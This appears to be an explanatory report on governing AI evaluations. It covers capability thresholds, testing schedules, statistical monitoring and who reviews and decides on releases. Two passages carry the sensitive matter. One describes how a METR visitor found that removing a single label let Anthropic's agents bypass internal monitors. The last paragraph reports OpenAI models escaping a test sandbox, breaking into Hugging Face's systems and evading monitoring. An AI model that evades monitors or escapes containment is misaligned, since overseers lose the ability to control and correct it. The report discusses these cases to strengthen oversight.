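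OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains something like the insurer's gate. Before deployment, the company tests the model against performance levels, set in advance, that indicate it may have reached a capability threshold. Some tests can help rule a capability out but cannot establish it. For example, a model that can't exploit a published software flaw is unlikely to find and exploit unknown ones, assuming that the testers brought out its full ability. But exploiting the published flaw shows only one of the skills that a real attack requires.

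OpenAI therefore makes the final finding by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including the test results and how sound the test methods were. The wording of the thresholds also calls for judgement. For instance, a model reaches the highest cyber tier if it can produce working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and a benchmark score can't determine how many systems count as "many".

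In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached Critical, the company's top level. Although it had no firm finding yet, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firm finding on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full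 control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of these results. A gate based only on ExploitBench would have reached the same answer sooner, but a model that had memorised the solutions would also have triggered it.

Astra could still be released after reaching the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development as well as before deployment. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards did so, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3. This second judgement concerned the risk that remained after the safeguards.

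### Fixed thresholds or judgement

Anthropic had committed to extra safety work once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level AI researcher. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model fell short of this threshold. But Anthropic (2026) added that to confidently rule out that the model had crossed it now required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". So it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as though the model had crossed the threshold. It explained in the report that it didn't want to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments".

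Later that month, Anthropic (2026) described the same difficulty with biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory study also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models tend to be available before such studies end. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, once a model gets nearly every question right, the questions provide almost no information about how capable it is.

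Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 shows how judgement can go wrong when tests can't settle the question. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have counted as ruling it out. Five people first chose a higher answer. After Anthropic followed up with them, 15 of the 16 gave the lowest answer and one never answered the question directly. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

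METR soon met the same limit in its own tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities, so it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

Even a more numerical threshold still required judgement. Anthropic's newer policy sets one at AI doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in that version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly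 exceed two.

People who studied the evidence still disagreed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The measurement was nowhere near precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the right precautions are unlikely to differ much between the two.

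Critics of relying on judgement worry more about motive than precision, because a company that wants to release a model also decides how to read ambiguous evidence about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but would rather they kept to it. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, which a purely mechanical rule would not require.

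Companies can also change their written thresholds. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. One clarified that "doubling" meant the pace of progress and not the productivity of researchers, and another revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company had always been able to make such changes. A clearer definition is an improvement, but if it comes just as a model approaches the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company changed it for clarity or convenience.

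A fixed threshold is better for the insurer's pass rate because the insurer measures nearly the thing it cares about, repeats the test for every release and can check later how often the gate was wrong. A fixed score for dangerous capabilities works better as a trigger for investigation than as the final decision. The company can still commit in advance to what happens if the investigation is inconclusive. OpenAI treats a model as over the threshold when it can't rule that out. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, as does the insurer's requirement that the whole range lie below a three-point fall.

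That default has drawbacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin for its cyber safeguards and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. As tests become less able to rule anything out, a strict version of the default would eventually classify every new model as dangerous. The threshold would then no longer separate one model from another, and the decision would rest on the safeguards.

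Judgement is easier to trust when outsiders can inspect it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured written arguments that set out the evidence about a risk, like those already used in aviation and nuclear power, though the company calls full safety cases an aspiration. METR could criticise the staff survey because Anthropic had shared the questions and a summary of its follow-ups. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public can see the conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

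## How often to evaluate: each deployment, daily, weekly, monthly and beyond

A release gate compares two versions at one moment. After the hypothetical insurer releases its assistant, the policy documents, the customers' questions and the supplier's servers keep changing, so the insurer needs to keep evaluating the assistant on a regular schedule for as long as it is in use.

How often to test depends partly on how fast things change. The insurer revises its policy terms once a year and its prompt a few times a month, but customers' questions can change overnight after a storm. It also depends on how much harm builds up before anyone notices. Customers have 30 days to report damage. If the assistant starts telling them there is no deadline, and the insurer finds out within a week, the insurer can still write to them in time. A monthly check might find the error only after some customers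 had lost their claims, so the insurer has to check what the assistant says about deadlines more often than it checks tone.

Cost limits how often the insurer can test. Having people read both versions' replies to 500 test questions costs $4,000 at $4 a reading, too much to spend every time someone edits a sentence of the prompt. The team also can't detect some problems until it has scored enough outputs. A service with 20 conversations a day needs ten days to collect the 200 that the insurer collects in one.

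### The insurer's schedule

| When | What runs | Who scores | What it can detect | Who reads the result | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every deployment | 500 fixed questions put to the old and new versions, plus attempts to extract personal data | Model grader, then people where its verdicts differ | A three-point fall | Evaluation lead, independent reviewer, product head | A stop at the release gate |
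| Daily | 200 live conversations | Model grader, with people reading about 50 | A ten-point fall, or one dangerous reply | Evaluation lead | A return to the previous version |
| Weekly | The week's 1,400 scores pooled, the fixed questions again, and 10–20 unusual conversations | Model grader and a claims specialist | A three-point fall | Evaluation lead, product head | A correction to the prompt or documents |
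| Monthly | 6,000 scores pooled, 100 conversations read afresh, old replies rescored | Claims specialists and other evaluators | A 1.4-point fall, new kinds of failure, evaluator drift | Product head, chief risk officer, independent reviewer | New criteria, or withdrawal of a feature |
| After an event | Questions chosen to fit the event | A claims specialist | The suspected fault | Evaluation lead, and the chief risk officer if customers could lose money | Corrections to customers, or a halt |

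The model grader makes it affordable to test every deployment. Scoring 1,000 replies on five criteria costs about $8 at the price per call used earlier. If the two versions get different verdicts on 34 of the 500 questions, people read those 68 replies for $272. They also read 50 replies to questions where the verdicts matched, for $200, in case the grader missed the same fault in both versions. The total is about $480. For a new model, the insurer should still pay for people to read every reply.

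Daily scoring catches sudden, large drops in quality and individual dangerous replies, such as one that leaks another customer's data. The evaluation lead can act on a single dangerous reply without a statistical test.

The weekly run repeats the fixed questions to show whether a lower live pass rate comes from the assistant or from harder questions. The insurer should replace some of the fixed questions every few months, or the people who write the prompt will gradually tune it to those questions.

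Some changes require an evaluation outside the regular schedule. If the supplier announces an update, the insurer repeats the full comparison before switching to it. If the insurer opens the assistant to life-insurance customers, a specialist writes new questions, because none of the existing 500 covers life insurance.

A complaint needs a more targeted search. When a customer reports that the assistant gave her a false deadline, a specialist asks the current version her question 20 times. If the assistant gets it wrong one time in ten, a single retry will usually miss the error, but 20 tries have an 88% chance of reproducing it. The specialist then reads every similar conversation from the past month, which costs $120 if there are 30 and may identify other customers who need a correction while they can still claim.

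### What a day, a week and a month can reveal

The insurer can pool daily scores to detect smaller changes. The figures below assume that the pass rate starts at 90% and that the team compares each period with an equally large baseline from before the fall. They use the common settings from the release gate, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall.

| Period | Scored outputs | Fall it can reliably reveal | Extra bad replies by then |
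|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 200 | About 10 points | 20 |
| One week | 1,400 | About 3 points | 42 |
| One month | 6,000 | About 1.4 points | 84 |

A small fall in quality can harm more customers than a large one because it takes longer to detect. Halving the size of a fall roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed to detect it, so about twice as many customers get a bad reply in the meantime. The chief risk officer should therefore read the monthly result, even though a 1.4-point fall sounds trivial.

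A larger baseline lets the insurer detect smaller falls. If it compares one day with the previous month's 6,000 outputs instead of with another single day, it can reliably detect a fall of about 6.6 points. For a week, the smallest fall it can reliably detect drops from 3 points to about 2.4. But if the baseline moves forward every month, small monthly falls can add up unnoticed, just as they can from release to release, so the insurer should also keep a fixed baseline from soon after the release.

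Pooling assumes that the days in a period are alike. If the assistant gets six points worse on a Thursday and stays that way, the Monday-to-Sunday average falls by only 3.4 points, so the team needs to see daily figures as well as the weekly total. Conversations on the same day can also be similar. After a storm, 60 customers may ask about flooded cellars, and one wrong document can make all 60 replies wrong. Those replies contain much less information than 60 unrelated ones, so an ordinary statistical test will overstate how certain the result is.

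The grader's mistakes also make changes look smaller, as evaluators' mistakes do at the release gate. If the grader fails 70% of bad replies and 3% of good ones, a ten-point fall in the share of good replies looks like 6.7 points, and one day of data may not be enough to detect it.

False statements need their own count here too. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% of replies requires about 900 outputs in each sample being compared, or four and a half days of conversations.

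### False alarms from testing every day

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, will wrongly signal a fall in performance about 18 times a year (365 × 0.05). In a month when nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Separate daily tests of five criteria would produce about 91 false alarms a year. People who have investigated a dozen false alarms may well ignore the next alarm, which could be real.

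If the insurer cut the daily test's false-alarm rate to 0.1%, it would expect one false alarm every two or three years, but the test would reliably detect only falls of about 15 points or more.

Repeatedly testing results as they accumulate causes a similar problem. A team might test a new version on Monday's scores, then on Monday's and Tuesday's together, and so on until a result looks significant. This practice raised many false alarms in Li's experiments with model graders.

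A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks from the start. Suppose the insurer tries a new version on some customers and wants to stop if 15% of its replies fail instead of the usual 10%. It begins with a running score of 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.15 ÷ 0.10, or 1.5, because failures are 1.5 times as common in a version that bad. Each pass multiplies it by 0.85 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.944:

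running score = 1.5^failures × 0.944^passes

The trial stops if the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 10%, the chance of that happening is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks the score. A good version typically fails on 20 of 200 replies, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.11. If 30 of the 200 replies fail, the score rises to about 11.6, and another 45 replies at the same failure rate take it past 20. On average, the test needs about 245 replies to detect a version with a 15% failure rate.

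*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends at most two days at 10% of traffic for a first trial. For the insurer, that would yield only 40 conversations, and collecting 245 would take about 12 days. A service with a million conversations a day can gather plenty of evidence in 24 hours, but the insurer needs a longer trial or a larger share of its customers.

For continuous monitoring, the insurer needs to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls lower, a method called a CUSUM chart. Otherwise, after three good months, the score would be so close to zero that a bad version would need about 80 days to bring it back up. With resets, the limit of 20 no longer guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate, because the score keeps getting new chances to rise. But the average number of outputs between false alarms is at least equal to the limit. If the insurer sets the limit at 73,000, the number of outputs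 it scores in a year, false alarms will be at least a year apart on average. It would still detect a 15% failure rate in about four and a half days. The false-alarm guarantee is conservative, so a team that simulated its own process could probably set a lower limit and detect the problem sooner.

The method requires a known normal failure rate and is set to detect a particular size of change. If the rate rose from 10% to 12%, the score would usually still drift downwards, so the insurer also needs the monthly comparison.

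### Faults that appear between releases

Two accounts from Anthropic show how a system can get worse without a new model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to Anthropic's coding tool and related products.

| What changed | Began | Fixed or reversed | What users noticed |
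|---|---|---|---|
| Routing sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5, 2025 | September 4–16 | Worse replies |
| Engineers misconfigured some servers | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, errors in code |
| New code for choosing each word exposed a hidden bug | Late August | September 4–12 | Lower-quality replies |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Less intelligent coding |
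| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies | April 16 | April 20 | Worse coding |

At first, the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a similar fault caused 0.8% of the insurer's replies to fail instead of pass, the insurer would need about 18,000 outputs on each side of the comparison, or three months of conversations, to detect it. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the fault more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour.

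About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were then likely to go there too. The faults therefore gave some people a consistently bad experience while others saw nothing wrong. A separate pass rate for each server type could reveal this pattern, which an average over all users would hide.

Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried changes on small groups first. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still complete the task. The company said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect users' complaints with particular changes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

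In response, the company began developing more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The insurer could run a similar check on every reply at almost no cost, and the check would detect Thai characters in an English answer long before the pass rate changed.

More frequent testing wouldn't have solved every problem in the 2026 account. The length instruction limited Claude's text between actions to 25 words and its final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks without finding a regression. After users complained, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The earlier tests ran long enough but didn't measure the ability that declined.

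The bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions on the command-line version, which made it harder to reproduce. Staff often use a different build from customers, so Anthropic plans to have more staff use the public one.

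Anthropic deliberately reduced reasoning effort after internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. It judged the tradeoff worthwhile, but users disagreed. Changing how often evaluations run does not correct a wrong view of what users value, although reviewing complaints sooner might have shortened the 34 days before Anthropic reversed the change.

The company now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If a change could make the model less capable, the company also releases it gradually, with *soak periods* in which the change runs for some time before the rollout continues. The company had already lost some trust because of the delay. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

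Both accounts are Anthropic's own, but they show that requesting a fixed model version doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, because the supplier can still change the servers, the settings or the code around it. The effect can also depend on the sales channel. At its peak, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service but only 0.18% on Amazon's. The insurer should therefore test the service it buys. It should also keep a dated log of its own changes and its supplier's announcements alongside its complaints, so that the evaluation lead can see what changed shortly before complaints rose.

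### Reading conversations without a rubric

Pass rates reveal only the failures that the rubric covers. To find others, somebody has to read conversations and write down what went wrong. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025), part of a practitioners' guide to AI evaluation, recommends reading at least 100 fresh *traces* in each review, which are full records of interactions, including any documents or tools the system used. The guide suggests a review typically every two to four weeks, with a quick look at 10–20 traces each week in between.

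According to the guide, new systems need a full review every week until the kinds of failure stabilize, while mature systems may need one only monthly. The guide also recommends an extra review after a major change, an incident, a surge in complaints or an unexplained shift in scores.

This advice is based on experience with working systems, and the guide includes no experiment comparing it with other schedules. Arithmetic gives it some support. If 3% of conversations contain a given kind of failure, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 20 has a 46% chance. For a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations, the chances are 63% and 18%. A monthly review of 100 conversations will miss some of the rarer problems, but it has a reasonable chance of finding them within a few months.

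The guide suggests focusing the weekly reading on unusual cases, such as very long conversations or those with several retries. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it would miss the reply about the burst pipe, because that customer would probably thank the assistant and leave. The conversation would be short and look successful. Random samples are better for finding confident mistakes like this, and readers need to know the policy well enough to recognise them.

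### Longer intervals for dangerous capabilities

A frontier developer can't repeat its most demanding tests every day, because a rushed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers may need weeks for *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to find everything a model can do.

In its first year, Anthropic's safety policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months so that teams wouldn't have to rush. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. That admission makes the explanation more believable, although the company was judging its own missed deadline. The longer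 interval also leaves more time for a model to improve unnoticed.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, each report describes the company's models and risks as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The reports don't accompany each new model, and a single interval can include more than one release. For example, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6 into its coding tool in February 2026 and released Opus 4.7 in April.

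Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model or the automation of AI research. The policy doesn't require the company to publish an analysis before internal use begins, and staff may have been using the model for some time before the company makes that determination.

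OpenAI also combines a regular schedule with triggers. Every six months, it decides whether to update the risk report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it will reassess the risks sooner if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting them no longer hold. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, riskier connections to other systems, and a serious incident.

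The lighter tests that OpenAI may run at trigger points help it decide whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. This is a sensible use of lighter tests if a worrying result leads to a full assessment. Under the framework, OpenAI only "may from time to time" run them, which is a weaker commitment than the insurer's rule of testing every deployment. OpenAI also reviews the framework at least once every 12 months.

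The EU code addresses how long an evaluation should last as well as how often a company should reconsider its results. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that an appendix to the code lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The same article describes METR's access to GPT-5 in 2025, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model at the time. METR received access on July 10, tested for three weeks and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, so even then it had only six days before release to act on anything METR found.

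### A minimum testing period before internal use

Testing before public release comes too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that a developer's staff could misuse a powerful model, the model could act against its developer's wishes during internal use, and someone could steal it. METR therefore called for earlier evaluations and more security during development.

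On November 11, 2026, a researcher writing as annawang proposed a waiting period for new checkpoints in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A *checkpoint* is a saved state of a model from some point in its training. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact checkpoint, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving memory, long tasks or large groups of AI agents, take longer to appear.

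The hash prevents a developer from testing one version and then using another. Training could continue during the wait. annawang argued that blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Research methods would also keep improving during the pause, so the next model might make a larger jump. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, and the auditor could allow early use of a named checkpoint in an emergency.

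Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a related rule for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require developers to wait, initially for a suggested 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of future models. This commitment is narrower than annawang's proposal because staff could use the new model for other work during those 14 days.

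Critics who want to slow AI development consider these waits too short. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how long such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because researchers would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker. Amodei had earlier written about the benefits of gaining an extra year or two.

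Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reached similar figures. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Both estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

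Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models led to an uncontrollable AI, a 14-day wait for each would gain 84 days. He thinks a company in that position should stop, whatever its competitors do.

These objections concern the pace of AI development. A short wait could still be worthwhile if it gave testers time to find a dangerous fault before thousands of employees, or the company's own automated research, began to rely on the model. But 14 calendar days include only ten business days, half of what the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations, and annawang's initial 10 days include even fewer. Anthropic's commitment, as Häggström quotes it, also restricts what the company does with a new model but does not require any particular test during the wait. A period of 30 days or more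 would be easier to defend as time for testing.

A developer would miss some problems even with a long wait. OpenAI, for example, discovered how its model for very long tasks misbehaved only once staff were using it. If staff could only run the existing tests during the wait, they might not see such behaviour until afterwards. The tests would have to include long, realistic work under close monitoring, and the developer would still need to widen access gradually after the wait.

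There is also a dispute about whether the public should have to wait longer than the developer to use a new model. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. In November 2026, Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, went further, proposing that developers use only publicly released models for their own research. He argued that the gap between internal and public models makes progress harder for outsiders to see and intensifies the race between companies. His rule would narrow that gap, but it would also give companies a new reason to release models early, since their own researchers couldn't use a model until it was public.

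## Dividing the work: who runs, who reviews and who decides

The hypothetical insurer's schedule assigns a reader to every result, but that reader may not act on it. Suppose the weekly run shows a three-point fall on a Friday. The evaluation lead sends the figures to the product head and expects to be told to correct the prompt. The product head sees a familiar report and expects the evaluation lead to call if anything is urgent. By Monday nobody has done anything, because each was waiting to hear from the other.

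A release involves seven jobs: owning the rubric, running the tests, scoring the outputs, checking the method, recommending a decision, making the decision and monitoring the system afterwards. One person can do several of these. Running tests and monitoring the live system go well together because both involve looking for faults. Other combinations are risky. Someone who owns the rubric and also wants the release can relax a criterion that the new version fails. If the person who recommends a decision also makes it, nobody else can reject the recommendation.

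### The responsibility matrix

Many organisations write the division down in a *responsibility matrix*, also known as RACI after its four roles. The person *responsible* for a job does the work. The person *accountable* answers for the result and settles disputes about it. People *consulted* give their views beforehand, and people *informed* hear about the result afterwards. The matrix below, for the invented insurer, adds to the standard version a deputy for each accountable person and a time limit in working days.

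| Job | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed | Deputy | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the rubric | Claims specialists | Head of claims | Evaluation lead, product head | Evaluators | Senior claims specialist | 5 days to rule on a proposed change |
| Running the tests | Test engineer | Evaluation lead | Product engineers | Independent reviewer | Senior evaluator | 1 day |
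| Scoring | Evaluators | Evaluation lead | Claims specialist, on disputed replies | Independent reviewer | Senior evaluator | 5 days |
| Checking the method | Independent reviewer | Independent reviewer | Evaluation lead | Chief risk officer | Model validator from the pricing department | 2 days |
| Recommending | Evaluation lead | Evaluation lead | Independent reviewer, head of claims | Chief risk officer | Senior evaluator | 1 day |
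| Deciding on the release | Product head | Product head | Chief risk officer, independent reviewer | Head of claims, call centre | Chief operating officer | 2 days |
| Watching after release | Duty manager | Evaluation lead | Claims specialist | Product head, chief risk officer | Senior evaluator | 1 hour for a dangerous reply, otherwise 1 day |

The insurer's own copy should give people's names, because "the risk team" can't answer a phone.

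Evaluating a new model takes up to 11 days from first test to decision, and scoring takes nearly half of that. Reading 1,000 replies at six minutes each takes 100 hours, or about 17 hours for each of six evaluators. Spreading this work over five days leaves them time for breaks and for the ordinary daily conversations.

Each row has one accountable person. With two, each may assume that the other has checked, as happened on that Friday, and nobody can settle a disagreement. A committee can be accountable if it has a chair and a voting rule. Several people can share the responsible role because the accountable person notices if the work doesn't get done.

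Deputies need the same authority as the people they replace, and they shouldn't come from the group whose work they would be checking. If the independent reviewer is on holiday, a product engineer shouldn't fill in, however well qualified. The insurer's pricing department already employs people who validate statistical models, and one of them could learn the assistant's tests in a few days.

A time limit also needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. If the product head and the deputy both fail to decide within two days, the new version is not released. If nobody responds within an hour to a reply that leaks personal data, the duty manager switches back to the old version without asking anyone. Both defaults are easier to undo than the alternative. They can still do harm, because a blocked release may contain the fix for a fault that customers meet every day.

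It's reasonable to leave the decision with the product head so long as other people produce and check the evidence. The product head has wanted the new version out from the start, but answers for quality as well as for delays and running costs. A chief risk officer would be blamed for wrongly passing a version and hardly at all for wrongly blocking one, and so might block too many.

The matrix does not show who can block a release. It lists the chief risk officer as "consulted" on the release decision, which could mean that nothing ships without the officer's agreement, or that the product head reads the officer's advice only after announcing the launch. The insurer therefore needs to add a column for blocking authority and should fill it in before a release is in dispute.

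### Why builders shouldn't be the only judges

An engineer who wrote the assistant's prompt knows the purpose of every sentence in it. When the assistant replies "Some exclusions apply", the reply looks adequate to her because she knows it refers to the pipe repair, but a customer wouldn't know that. Builders also tend to test the situations they designed for and to phrase test questions in the words they had in mind while building. All of this can happen in good faith, but a bonus tied to the launch date gives builders another reason to judge doubtful replies leniently.

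Builders of safety systems have the same trouble. In March 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic, trying to defeat some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the governance institute GovAI, reports that the monitoring covered only traffic labeled as Claude Code. Changing a single software setting removed the label, and the agent's work then bypassed the monitors entirely. A separate bug left calls to *subagents*, helper agents that an agent starts for itself, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it, which suggests that its engineers wanted the monitoring to work and hadn't noticed the bug.

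Builders should still take part because they know which component was finished in a hurry and which test questions resemble the examples in the prompt. At the insurer, they can suggest attacks, explain odd results and correct factual errors in the report, but somebody else should write the verdict.

### Three lines

Banks and insurers separate these roles using the *three-lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the people who build and run something and are responsible for its risks. The second line, usually risk management and compliance, sets limits and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs and reports to the board rather than management.

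At the invented insurer, the product head and the engineers are the first line, and the chief risk officer and the independent reviewer are the second. Once a year, the auditors might pick three past releases and check whether the team set the thresholds before seeing the results and whether anyone answered the reviewer's objections. They don't score conversations. Which line the evaluation lead belongs to depends on who sets the lead's pay. A lead who reports to the product head is in the first line, whatever the job title, so the reviewer should look harder at the choice of test questions.

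In a 2023 paper, Jonas Schuett applied the three lines of defense model to AI companies and argued that it could expose risks nobody had been assigned to cover. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly separates those who own a risk from those who support and monitor its management and those who provide assurance to the board. There is little good evidence that the three lines model prevents failures, even in banking, where it has been standard for years.

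The most common complaint about reviewers from outside the team is that they don't understand the work. A reviewer in the risk department may know nothing about how the assistant retrieves policy documents. She may approve a test that misses the obvious weakness, or demand three weeks of checks on something harmless. Engineers then learn to treat her review as a formality.

METR's visit to Anthropic is a partial answer. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, but its visitor found it after gaining that knowledge during three weeks of access. A reviewer can stay independent in pay and reporting line while sitting with the engineers, reading their logs and attending their meetings. The insurer could give its independent reviewer a week with the product team before each major release. It could also recruit former engineers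 as reviewers, as long as nobody reviews a system they built. Three weeks is a lot of someone's time, though, and reviewers who spend long enough with a team may come to share its assumptions.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's summer 2026 reorganisation centred on the same choice between a separate team and experts placed close to the work. The company's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

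The next month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats the newspaper's account. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, had moved to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI described the change as streamlining.

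OpenAI disputed this on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web added the response to its article, admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

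The accounts agree that different people own different risks but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Part of the disagreement may be over what "team" meant in the first place. OpenAI had listed Preparedness among its safety "subteams and projects" in a company survey included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's report that grades AI companies on safety. If Preparedness was a project, the company could give it to new owners and sincerely deny that it had abolished anything.

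Dividing the work by subject makes sense because a biologist and a security researcher need different tests and because, as The Next Web points out, a central department can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them. But some dangers span several subjects. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also evaded internal monitoring. The cyber lead and the lead for self-improvement could each have found their own part of that behaviour tolerable, so someone also has to assess the behaviour as a whole.

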